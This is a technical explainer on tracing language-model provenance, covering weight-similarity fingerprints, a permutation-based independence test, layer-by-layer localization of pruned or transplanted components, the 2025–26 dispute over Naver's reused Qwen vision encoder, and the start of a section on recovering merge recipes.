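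The problem is worse for methods that compare what models compute instead of their weights. Several of these use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that one model represents similarly are also represented similarly in the other. REEF, one such fingerprinting method, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied CKA to seven models, none of which derives from another. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, even after they corrected a known bias in the measure. Without the correction, two sets of random numbers scored as high as 0.976.

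Tang and colleagues then replaced the weights of the seven models with random ones and repeated the comparison. The average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training raises the scores of unrelated models, probably because developers train on similar text. When they ran REEF itself with the bias corrected, a small Qwen3 model scored 0.674 against its fine-tuned version and 0.685 against a Qwen2.5 model that they class as unrelated.

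A score therefore has to be compared with a background distribution, which is the range of scores the same measure gives between models known to be unrelated, preferably with the same architecture. Collecting these scores takes work, and there may be few suitable models. For some models, the investigator can instead construct the background distribution from the two models being compared.

### The independence test

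*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models' weights are related. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. Everything else about their training can be the same, so two models trained on identical data still count as independent, as do a teacher and a student trained only on the teacher's outputs.

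The test uses the MLP blocks. In Llama-style models, each block has three matrices. The gate matrix G and the up-projection matrix U each turn the input x into thousands of numbers, one for every hidden unit. The block passes the gate's numbers through a simple function σ, multiplies the two sets together unit by unit (written ⊙), and uses the down-projection matrix D to return the result to its original size:

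output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Each hidden unit, or neuron, has one row of G, one row of U and one column of D. As in any hidden layer, reordering the units doesn't change the output, provided that the rows of G and U and the columns of D all follow the same new order.

A model's random starting weights are equally likely under every numbering of its units, and standard training applies the same rule to each unit, whatever its number. Starting from the same weights with the units reordered would have produced the same final model with its units reordered in the same way. A copy of the first model with its units shuffled is therefore exactly as probable an outcome of training as the model itself.

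Now suppose that the second model really is unrelated. Its weights contain no information about how the first model's units happen to be numbered, so the real first model should resemble it no more than the shuffled copies do. The investigator makes T shuffled copies, measures how similar each one is to the second model, and counts the number k that score higher than the original. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the two models were unrelated:

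p = (1 + k)/(T + 1)

If the original has a higher similarity score than all 99 copies, p is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues call the p-value exact because, under their assumptions, unrelated models give a p-value of 0.01 or less exactly 1% of the time. This holds for any measure of similarity and any training data. A poor measure only makes the test less likely to detect a real relationship.

The test can work with a measure that fails on its own. Earlier researchers had dismissed the plain distance between two models' weights because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared that distance with the distances for shuffled copies, and the comparison reliably separated related from unrelated pairs.

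### Matching the units

With T shuffled copies, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(T + 1), so reaching one in a billion would take about a billion copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by examining how the units are numbered. They compute the cosine similarity between every unit's row in the first model's up-projection matrix and every unit's row in the second's. An algorithm then pairs the units one to one to maximize the total similarity.

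If the second model is a fine-tune of the first, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, every possible pairing is equally likely. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the natural order. For h units, where d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's, the formula is:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here are two examples with six units:

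| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Σd² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in a related model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.943 |
| Partner in an unrelated model | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 0.086 |

In the first row, only units 5 and 6 are swapped, so Σd² is 1 + 1 = 2 and r is 1 − 12/210. In the second row, the squared differences are 9, 1, 9, 4, 0 and 9, so r is 1 − 192/210.

To turn r into a p-value, Zhu and colleagues compute t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and look up the chance of a larger value in Student's t distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 0.0024 for the first row and about 0.44 for the second. The t distribution is an approximation that improves as the number of units grows, and with six units it is rough. Of the 720 possible pairings, six are at least as close to the natural order as the first row (the natural order and the five that swap two neighbours),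 so the true chance is 6/720, or 0.0083.

Six units can never give strong evidence, since even a perfect match happens by chance once in 720 tries. Each MLP block in Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, which can pair up in more than 10^53,000 ways. The correlation between random pairings also shrinks as the number of units grows. Its typical size is 1/√(h − 1), which is 0.45 for six units and 0.008 for 14,336. The correlation of 0.086 in the second row is unremarkable for six units, but in a block that large it would be about ten times the typical size, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. In an ordinary fine-tune, nearly every unit pairs with its counterpart, so r is close to 1 and the p-value is too small for a computer to store in the usual format.

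### Combining the layers

A model with 32 layers gives 32 p-values, and Fisher's method combines them into one. It adds up their natural logarithms, multiplies the total by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each layer:

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

Two layers with p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017. If all 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, which is weak evidence for any single layer, the combined value would be about 0.00000002.

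Fisher's method is valid only if the layers' p-values are independent when the models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, using the fact that the units in one layer can be reordered without affecting the rest of the model.

### What the test assumes

The exact guarantee requires that one of the two models start from random weights that favour no particular numbering of its units, and that its training treat all units alike. Common training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam meet the training condition, but a method that set each unit's learning rate according to its number would not. Zhu and colleagues provide the slightly more general proof needed for dropout, which switches off random units during training.

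The guarantee requires no assumptions about the other model. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore trust a low p-value without trusting the company under suspicion. A high p-value is much less informative. If the suspected company fine-tuned the developer's model and then shuffled the units, the pairing would look random and the test would miss the relationship. The two models must also have the same architecture, so this version of the test can't be used on a pruned model with fewer units.

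If two developers happened to use the same initialisation code and random seed, their starting weights would be identical, and the test could correctly reject independence even though neither had copied anything. Cisco's definition of provenance excludes models that share only a seed. Matching code and seeds are unlikely between companies but plausible within a single company or research group, so an investigator should ask about seeds before treating a low p-value as proof of reuse.

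### Results on real models

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The models belong to six families, each descended from a different model trained from scratch, and 69 of the pairs are within a family. The team ran the matching test once on the up-projection weights and once on the units' activations, the values the units take when the model processes random tokens. Both versions gave all 69 related pairs a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could handle at full precision. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

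Models with the same name can have different parents, as two versions of the chatbot Vicuna show. Version 1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, and its p-value against Llama 2 was below the limit. Version 1.1 comes from the original LLaMA, and its p-values against Llama 2 were 0.16 and 0.64. Comparing models' next-word probabilities was far less reliable. By that measure, Code Llama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two unrelated models were.

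Llemma was the hardest case among the fine-tunes. Zhu and colleagues report that it was trained on 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5% of what Llama 2 had received. Its p-value was still below the limit. The low cosine that Wang and colleagues measured is compatible with this, because a unit can change a lot as long as it remains more similar to its original version than to the thousands of other units in the layer.

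The test also settled whether Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2-70B. The p-value was below the limit, so the two are related. Two other models of the same size and architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2-70B.

Similar training might produce false alarms, so Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The up-projection test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, and the activation test between 0.12 and 0.48. The experiment covers only a small part of a normal training run, since 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training. This limitation matters little for a test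 with a proven guarantee, but more for the second version of the test, which has no such proof.

### A version that works after reordering

The second version compares two pairings with each other instead of comparing one pairing with the stored order of the units. The investigator runs the same text through both models and records the activations that the gate and up-projection matrices produce for each unit. One pairing uses only the gate activations, and the other uses only the up-projection activations. Spearman's formula then measures how well the two pairings agree.

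Suppose someone fine-tunes a six-unit model and shuffles its units, so that the pairing with the original becomes [4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3]. The first version gives a correlation of 0.086 and misses the relationship. But the shuffle has to move each unit's gate row and up-projection row together, or the model would stop working. The gate rows and the up-projection rows therefore both give the pairing [4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3], and the second version gives a correlation of 1.

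This version also works when the models have different architectures. If one has fewer hidden units, the investigator pads its activations with zeros. Some older models, such as GPT-2, have no gate matrix, so Zhu and colleagues train a small gated block to imitate each model's original block and then compare the imitations. The comparison gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its predecessor, which OpenAI trained separately. The same approach can compare individual layers, which helps identify a transplanted component. It also tolerates some retraining of layers.

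The first version's exact guarantee relies on the fact that an unrelated model's weights cannot reflect an arbitrary numbering. The second version loses this guarantee because both pairings come from the same two models and could agree for reasons other than descent. For example, two separately trained models might each develop a unit that responds to French text, and the gate and up-projection activations might both pair those two units. Shuffled copies cannot rule this out, because shuffling changes both pairings in the same way.

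The evidence that this rarely happens is experimental. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the second version's results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, and all 69 related pairs were at or below the limit. The OLMo twins gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. One value as low as 0.03 is unsurprising among 16 results (four tests at four checkpoints). However, 141 pairs drawn from six families are not enough to establish how often a value as small as 10⁻⁶⁰ would occur by accident. Such a value is strong evidence, but an investigator shouldn't report it as a literal probability.

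### Aligning the embeddings first

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from the embeddings instead of the MLP blocks. Every layer reads and writes lists of numbers with the same dimensions as the embeddings, so anyone who reorders those dimensions or flips their signs has to do so throughout the model. AWM takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain, compares each embedding dimension in one model with each in the other, and finds the best one-to-one pairing. It then applies this pairing to the query and key matrices of every layer and compares them using an unbiased form of CKA, which rotation and rescaling do not affect. The final score is the average over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM first pairs the layers in a similar way. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer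 graphics card.

AWM gives a score instead of a p-value, so Zeng and colleagues measured how unrelated models score. They compared every pair within a group of ten unrelated models with about 7 billion parameters and a group of ten with about 13 billion, 90 pairs in all. On a scale where identical models score 100, AWM averaged 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.26 for the larger ones, and its highest score was 1.5. HuRef averaged 3.56 and 2.17, and REEF averaged 42 and 47, with some pairs above 95.

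They then scored 60 related pairs, ten for each of six ways of altering a model, including long further training, pruning and conversion to a mixture of experts. All 60 scored higher than all 90 unrelated pairs, so AWM's AUROC, the chance that a random related pair scores above a random unrelated one, was 1.0. HuRef reached 0.957, direct cosine comparison 0.860 and REEF 0.778. The gap is wider when the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, where AWM finds all the related pairs, HuRef finds 87% and direct cosine comparison finds 43%.

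Zeng and colleagues report how many standard deviations each related pair lies above the average for unrelated pairs. Most were more than 200 above it, including Llemma, whose further training they count as 700 billion tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, was 135 above on AWM but only 0.6 above on HuRef. The weakest AWM result, 12 standard deviations above the average, was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had pruned from an 8-billion-parameter one. Its raw score was only about 3.8 out of 100, but that is more than twice the highest score of any unrelated pair.

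AWM's perfect result on 150 pairs doesn't rule out failures on others. The 90 unrelated pairs come from only 20 models, and a model with an unusual new architecture could score outside their range. AWM also needs the two models' vocabularies to overlap. Its test set includes models that combine a language model with a vision encoder, but AWM compares only the language models. For the example assistant, it would detect the relationship with A, B and the base but provide no information about V.

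### Comparing singular values

Spectral methods compare weight matrices by their singular values, so they don't need to align the matrices first. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the amounts of stretch along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Reordering or rotating the rows or columns doesn't change them. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values of 3 and 1, and swapping its rows leaves them the same.

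Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, multiplies attention matrices in pairs, much as HuRef does but without the embeddings. It computes the singular values of the products, keeps the largest ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and measures how much the two models' lists of values differ. An alignment algorithm handles models with different numbers of layers. The investigator needs the attention weights but no text.

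*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses only the query and key matrices from the first few layers. It takes singular values from one product of these matrices and eigenvalues from another. These values form a fingerprint that stays the same when someone reorders the embedding's dimensions or changes the two matrices in ways that cancel out. Zhang and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning leaves the fingerprint mostly intact. By Weyl's inequality, changing a matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the change, so small changes to the weights have only small effects on the singular values.

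Zhang and colleagues also see a security advantage in using no inputs. HuRef depends on a choice of tokens, and they warn that a dishonest accuser could pick tokens that make two unrelated models look alike.

GhostSpec's similarity scores stay high even after heavy alteration. Llemma scored 0.95 out of 1 against Llama 2, compared with 0.51 for direct cosine comparison. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.89, while the cosine comparison gave zero because the matrices no longer had the same shape. On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed relationships) of 0.987, compared with 0.961 for REEF and 0.901 for direct cosine comparison. These F1 scores are all optimistic, because each method's threshold was the one that gave the highest score on those same pairs.

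The approach's weakness is that singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space but not in which directions. Two matrices can do different things and still have the same singular values, so separately trained models with similar designs could look alike. OPT-6.7B may be an example in Wang and colleagues' results. It is unrelated to Llama 2 but scored 0.50, almost exactly at the method's threshold between unrelated and related. A spectral match is a good reason to run a test that compares individual units or dimensions, but it is weaker evidence than a match on that test.

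| Method | What it compares | What it needs besides both sets of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine | Weights at the same position | Matrices of the same shape, with units in the same order | Raw score |
| HuRef | Products of matrices and embeddings | A choice of rare tokens | Raw score |
| Independence test, first version | The pairing of hidden units with their stored order | The same architecture and no reordering after training | Exact p-value |
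| Independence test, second version | Two pairings of the same hidden units | Sample text; imitation blocks for models without a gate matrix | A value that has behaved like a p-value in experiments |
| AWM | Query and key matrices after alignment | Overlapping vocabularies | Score to compare with a background distribution |
| GhostSpec and SELF | Singular values of attention products, plus eigenvalues in SELF | Nothing | Score to compare with a background distribution |

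### Why the tests don't show which model came first

Like any measure of distance, these methods give the same result in both directions, so none of them can tell a parent from its child. The symmetry is least obvious in the first version of the independence test, where swapping the models just reverses the pairing. If unit 4 in one model was paired with unit 7 in the other, unit 7 is now paired with unit 4, and the correlation doesn't change.

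Even a tiny p-value can't distinguish direct descent from common ancestry, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. An investigator who tested the example assistant only against C, the fine-tune its company never used, could show that the two models share starting weights but couldn't tell whether the company had copied C.

Establishing which model came first requires other evidence, such as release dates, dated checkpoints or training logs. Llama 2 clearly came before Miqu, because Meta had released it months before Miqu leaked. If both companies had kept their models private, the same p-value would have been compatible with copying in either direction, or with two fine-tunes of a third model.

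## Finding which part was transplanted

A company can copy a single component from someone else's model and train the rest from random weights. A test that gives one score for the whole model may miss the copied component.

### How a whole-model score hides a copied part

Suppose an investigator compares the example assistant with the multimodal model that V came from, whose language model is unrelated to the assistant's. Suppose also that V makes up 4% of the weights in each, roughly the vision model's share of PaLM-E. If the two language models have a similarity of 0.01 and the two encoders a similarity of 1, the average weighted by size is:

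0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05

That score is slightly above the usual score for unrelated models and far below that of a fine-tune. The investigator would probably rule out copying, even though the company copied V exactly.

Fisher's method, which combines the layers' p-values, can also miss modest evidence from a single layer. If one layer out of 32 has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 31 are unrelated, the combined p-value is typically about 0.08. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in one layer would still produce a tiny combined p-value, but it would not show which layer was responsible.

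Some comparisons cannot be run because the two models differ in shape or architecture. Comparisons that pair layers by number miss any layer that has moved to a different position.

### Comparing every block with every other

Zhu and colleagues compare each part of one model with each part of the other, which they call localized testing. They apply the second version of their independence test to every pair of MLP blocks, one from each model. This version checks whether two pairings of the hidden units agree. The blocks can have different widths and come from different depths. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 MLP blocks, one per layer, and Llama 3.2-3B has 28, so comparing them takes 32 × 28 = 896 tests.

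With so many tests, some low p-values will occur by chance. If the two models were unrelated and the investigator accepted any p-value below 0.05, about 45 of the 896 pairs would look like matches. Even a limit of 0.01 would give about nine. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk of a false match by the number of tests:

0.05 / 896 ≈ 0.000056

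If the investigator accepts only p-values below 0.000056, the chance of even one false match among the 896 pairs is at most 5%. For a 1% risk, the limit is 0.000011. Equivalently, the investigator can multiply each p-value by 896 and compare the result with 0.05 or 0.01. A p-value of one in a million becomes about 0.0009. The correction remains valid even though the tests are related to each other, with each block taking part in 28 or 32 of them.

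Zhu and colleagues used a limit of 0.0001 for this comparison, which allows up to a 9% chance of at least one false match. That is slightly looser than the usual 5%, but it makes little difference when most blocks match. Correcting for the number of tests matters more when an investigator has one apparent match and no other evidence. The correction must cover every test in the search. Comparing a 28-block model with 100 candidates of 32 blocks each takes 89,600 tests, which lowers the limit for a 5% risk to about 0.0000006.

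The correction cannot fix a faulty p-value, and the second version of the independence test is not proven to give valid ones. An investigator should therefore prefer matches with p-values far below the limit. The order of the matches is a further check, since copied layers usually stay in their original order and chance matches would be scattered. If 28 blocks were matched with 28 others at random, the chance that all would be in the same order is about one in 3 × 10²⁹.

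### Which layers survived pruning

Meta had disclosed that it made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues used localized testing to work out which blocks Meta had kept. Each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2-3B matched a block of the larger model, in the same order. The larger model's blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no match, so Meta appears to have removed every sixth block, starting with block 11.

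The test can also trace individual hidden units, because it pairs each unit in the small model with the most similar one in the large model. Meta had narrowed each MLP block from 14,336 units to 8,192. In the first block, the 8,192 remaining units matched units spread across the whole original block, not just its first 8,192, so comparing units by position would have failed.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same analysis on three other pruned models:

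| Pruned model | Source model | Blocks with a match | Matching blocks in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama 2-7B | 32 of 32 | 1–32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2-7B | 23 of 24 | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 | 1–15, 32 |

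The result for Llama 3.2-1B shows that a block without a match may still be a copy. Its blocks 12, 13 and 14 matched nothing, but blocks 7 to 11 matched every third block of the source (9, 12, 15, 18 and 21), and the last two matched 31 and 32. If the pattern continues, the three unmatched blocks correspond to 24, 27 and 30. Meta probably copied them from there, and pruning and later training changed them too much for the test to detect.

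The threshold for a match varied across these comparisons, from 10⁻⁴ for the Llama 3.2 models to 10⁻⁹⁰ for Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B and Minitron. This is harmless when the developers have disclosed where the models came from. In a dispute, an investigator should set the threshold before seeing the results, or the accused company can object that the investigator chose it to produce a match.

### Testing individual matrices

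A developer can also copy part of a layer. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model whose developers took some layers from Mistral-7B and built others differently. Zhu and colleagues applied the first version of their test to separate matrices from the embedding layer and the first layer of each model:

| Matrix | P-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention query | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention key | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
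| Attention value | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| MLP gate | 0.517 |
| MLP up-projection | 0.716 |
| MLP down-projection | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The standard version of the test checks only the up-projection matrix, so it would have found nothing in this layer. The query and value matrices leave no real doubt that the layer reuses Mistral's weights. The output matrix is inconclusive, because its p-value is 0.08 after correcting for eight tests.

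The MLP results are puzzling. The three MLP matrices work together on the same hidden units, so copying only the down-projection matrix would make little sense. An investigator could reasonably report that the two layers share weights, but would need more evidence to say which matrices the developers copied.

Zhu and colleagues did not combine these p-values with Fisher's method, because matrices within a layer, unlike separate MLP blocks, are not independent of each other.

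### Models with added layers

Unlike a pruned model, SOLAR-10.7B has more layers than its source. Upstage started from a 32-layer model with Mistral-7B's weights and stacked two overlapping copies of it. The source's layers 9 to 24 therefore appear twice, and SOLAR's layer 30 started as the source's layer 14.

Bin Adil and Aamir ran their scanner, modelDNA, on SOLAR and got the verdict "no match", but the scanner had not compared any layers. It skips all layer-by-layer comparisons when the number of layers differs, and it does not yet search for layers that have moved. Bin Adil and Aamir document this limitation, and the scanner reports the mismatch in layer counts. Even so, a hurried reader could take "no match" to mean that SOLAR is unrelated to Mistral-7B, which is false. The scanner's "insufficient" verdict would describe the outcome better.

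Comparing each of Mistral's 32 layers with each of SOLAR's 48 would take 1,536 tests. If later training had not changed the layers too much, the matches would form two overlapping runs, one starting at Mistral's layer 1 and the other at its layer 9. That pattern would show both where the weights came from and how Upstage assembled them.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, avoid aligning layers altogether. Their method, the Functional Network Fingerprint, borrows a technique from brain imaging. It has four steps:

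1. Run the same ten passages of text through both models and record the output of one layer in each.
2. Use independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of neurons in each model that tend to be active together.
3. Average each group's activity at every token, which gives a curve showing how the group responds over the course of a passage.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, average over the passages, and keep the highest of the 4,096 results.

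Each curve has one point per token, regardless of how many neurons the model has, so the method can compare models of different widths and depths. Liu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong. SOLAR scored 0.574 against Mistral-7B. Mistral-11B, a hobbyist's model with layers added in a similar way, scored 0.582 against Mistral-7B and 0.796 against SOLAR. REEF, the older method based on CKA, missed the relationship between SOLAR and Mistral-7B, with a score of only 0.323, although it gave Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B 0.992.

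The fingerprint also worked after heavy pruning. Liu and colleagues removed half the parameters from two Llama-based chatbots in four ways, and the pruned versions scored between 0.50 and 0.97 against the originals. One of those pairs scored 0.001 with REEF.

The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.377, between a Qwen2.5 model and Llama 3-8B. That is below SOLAR's 0.574, but Liu and colleagues report only seven unrelated pairs, and taking the highest of 4,096 correlations raises every score. More seriously, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.575 against Qwen1.5-7B and 0.537 against Qwen2.5-3B. Liu and colleagues count these as successes because the models belong to one family, but under Cisco's definition of provenance, sharing a developer is not enough to link two models. A score like SOLAR's could therefore come from copied weights or from one company training two models in a similar way. The score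 also doesn't identify particular layers, so the fingerprint is better for choosing candidates than for proving which part somebody copied.

### Naver's vision encoder

A dispute in South Korea was about a single component. In June 2025, the government announced a contest to develop AI models that Korean organisations could use without depending on foreign companies. In August it chose five teams, including Naver Cloud, to receive computing power and data. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the contest as a tournament, with an evaluation and an elimination roughly every six months. Naver unveiled its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, at the end of December (Naver, 2025).

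Within days, developers circulated a comparison between the model's vision encoder and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. News Space (2026) reported a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting the average from each list of weights, so the two figures are almost the same evidence. That evidence is still strong, because encoders trained from separate random starts would not be expected to match weight by weight.

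Naver admitted using the encoder. In The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, the company said it had chosen a proven, standardised component for engineering reasons, and denied that it lacked the technology to make its own. It compared the encoder to an "optic nerve" that passes signals to the model's brain, and said it had added its own training to help the model recognise Korean culture. Critics replied that an encoder also helps interpret images, and that Alibaba might withdraw permission to use it.

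The press disagreed about which Qwen model Naver had used. The Asia Business Daily and Digital Today called it Qwen 2.4, and News Space wrote "Qwen 2.4/2.5 series". Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), is the best authority and names Qwen2.5-VL. An investigator needs the exact version because different releases can have different weights and licences.

A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. Naver wrote in its technical report that its model "adopts the Vision Transformer (ViT) architecture from Qwen2.5-VL", which could describe an encoder with Qwen's design and Naver's own weights. The weight comparison showed that Naver had also reused Qwen's weights.

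### Whether the encoder had changed

The contest's rules were unclear. According to The Asia Business Daily, the call for proposals required a model developed domestically from design to pre-training, with no licensing issues involving other companies' models. Participants called this "from scratch", but a week before the evaluation the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had set no specific criteria for the term. An academic at Korea University thought Naver's model probably did not meet the call's requirements if they were read strictly. Naver said it could replace the encoder with its own.

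On 15 January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver. Digital Today reported that the company had passed the benchmark evaluation but failed on independence. *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports the ministry's explanation that developers could use open-source technology, but an independent model had to start from newly initialised weights. Kan and colleagues write that the government clarified this only after the teams had submitted their models, and that Naver had taken both its vision and audio encoders from Qwen.

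At the briefing, a vice minister gave a narrower reason, saying that using external encoders is common but that Naver had used the weights "as-is" and frozen, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver's technical report contradicts this. It describes the vision encoder as unfrozen throughout training so that it could learn to read Korean text and recognise local landmarks. The vice minister may have had another document in mind, since the transcript also mentions an audio encoder and the technical report describes only a vision encoder.

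The reported cosine supports Naver on this point. An exact copy would score 1, or very slightly less after rounding. The reported value was 0.9951, so Naver's encoder was not identical to the one it was compared with. That cosine corresponds to a change of about 10% of the original weights' length, if the change is perpendicular to them. Further training is the obvious explanation, but the developers might have compared the encoder with a different Qwen release. Someone with the weights could settle the question by comparing Naver's encoder with every version of Qwen2.5-VL.

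Knowing which part was transplanted wouldn't have helped Naver under a rule that weights must start from a random state. It could matter under the scoring the ministry promised for later rounds, which would depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

The encoder's size was also uncertain. The Asia Business Daily reported an industry estimate of about 12% of the model's parameters, which would be nearly four billion in a 32-billion-parameter model. That looks high, because the encoder Naver later trained itself has about 637 million parameters, or 2% of 32 billion. At either size, a score for the whole model would mostly have reflected the language model, which was not in dispute.

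The ministry invited new applications for the vacant place, including from eliminated teams, but Naver declined to apply. In June 2026, the company described a replacement encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*. The encoder is part of a smaller model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, which also has Naver's own audio encoder. Naver says it trained the image encoder from fully random weights on about 30 billion image–text samples, counting repeats. Comparing the encoder's weights with those of public encoders would test the claim about its origin.

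A high similarity score does not always mean that one model was copied from another. In the same weeks, critics who had accused Upstage of copying another model apologised after errors were found in how they had interpreted their statistics.

### Parts that remain hard to trace

Retraining a copied component makes it harder to recognise, but it may take a lot of retraining to hide the component's origin. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2-7B, and replaced its MLP blocks one at a time. Each replacement started from random weights, had twice as many hidden units, and was trained for 10,000 steps to reproduce the original block's outputs. They then compared the new block with the corresponding one in Llama 2. For 30 of the 32 blocks, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The weakest result, about 10⁻²⁶, was for block 31, where the replacement reproduced the original's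 outputs poorly.

This experiment shows that the test is hard to evade. The replacement blocks matched even though they contained no copied weights, because a block that learns to imitate another can develop similar hidden units. A match in one block is therefore evidence that somebody either copied the block or trained a replacement on its outputs, and the investigator needs other evidence to tell which. A high cosine similarity between weights at the same position would point to copying, since a block trained from new random weights would have its units in a different order.

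The tests are weaker on small parts. A perfect match on six hidden units has a one-in-720 chance of occurring at random, so it provides no evidence after correction for 896 tests. Ten units have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a perfect match would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.0002. An imperfect match would be weaker evidence.

Adapters are small and can also disappear into the model. A common type consists of two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product the developer adds to a matrix of the base model:

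W′ = W + PQ

Once the developer has done this, comparing W′ with public models will usually identify the base but not the adapter, because PQ is much smaller than W. An investigator who has the exact base can subtract it to recover PQ. If P has 16 columns, the difference has at most 16 non-zero singular values, whereas full fine-tuning normally leaves thousands. Rounding blurs this pattern, and further training can destroy it. The investigator should compare PQ with the candidate's product, because someone can change P and undo the change in Q without changing PQ. Published tests on copied adapters are hard to find, so there is no good estimate of how often this would work.

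Each row of an embedding matrix belongs to a token, and the tokenizer fixes the order of the tokens, so two companies that use the same tokenizer will have the same tokens in the same rows even if neither copied any weights. The argument from shuffled copies relies on an arbitrary numbering, so it applies to the embedding's dimensions but not to its tokens. If a developer changes the vocabulary by adding and removing rows, the investigator has to match the remaining tokens by their text before comparing the embeddings.

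The only way to trace a tokenizer is to compare its vocabulary and rules directly. Naver, for example, started from a tokenizer like OpenAI's tiktoken and replaced the rules for Korean and some rarely used ones with its own Korean rules. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner compares hashes of tokenizers, which would identify an exact copy but not an edited one like this. A long list of identical rules in the same order would be much better evidence.

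Naver also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to judge the quality of Korean documents, and used its scores to filter HyperCLOVA X's training text. The Qwen model influenced what HyperCLOVA X learned but contributed no weights, so comparing components would not reveal its role.

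## Recovering the recipe of a merge

Each parent of a merge contributes to every matrix, whereas a transplanted component is in one place. Relatedness tests would not show that the example assistant's language model is a merge, or that C contributed nothing to it.

Even with a finer measure of similarity, distance alone doesn't distinguish a merge from an ordinary fine-tune. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measured the distance between models as an angle, which is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 (a right angle, in radians) for unrelated ones. The median was 0.146 for 32 pairs of a merge and one of its parents, and 0.141 for 59 pairs of ordinary fine-tunes. To find out which models went into a merge, and in what shares, the investigator has to fit several candidates at once.

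### Why a merge can be taken apart

The common merging methods all compute, exactly or approximately, a weighted sum of the parents' weights. The parents' shares in this sum add up to one if the base model counts as a parent. Each weight in the merged model therefore gives one equation for the same few unknown shares, so a 7-billion-parameter model gives seven billion equations.

With so many equations, a sample is enough. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, uses a matrix's role, layer and size to choose which weights to read, so it reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. If the merge is 0.6 of A plus 0.4 of B everywhere, the same is true at those positions. The fit uses about 500,000 sampled weights, which take about two minutes to collect and require downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes.

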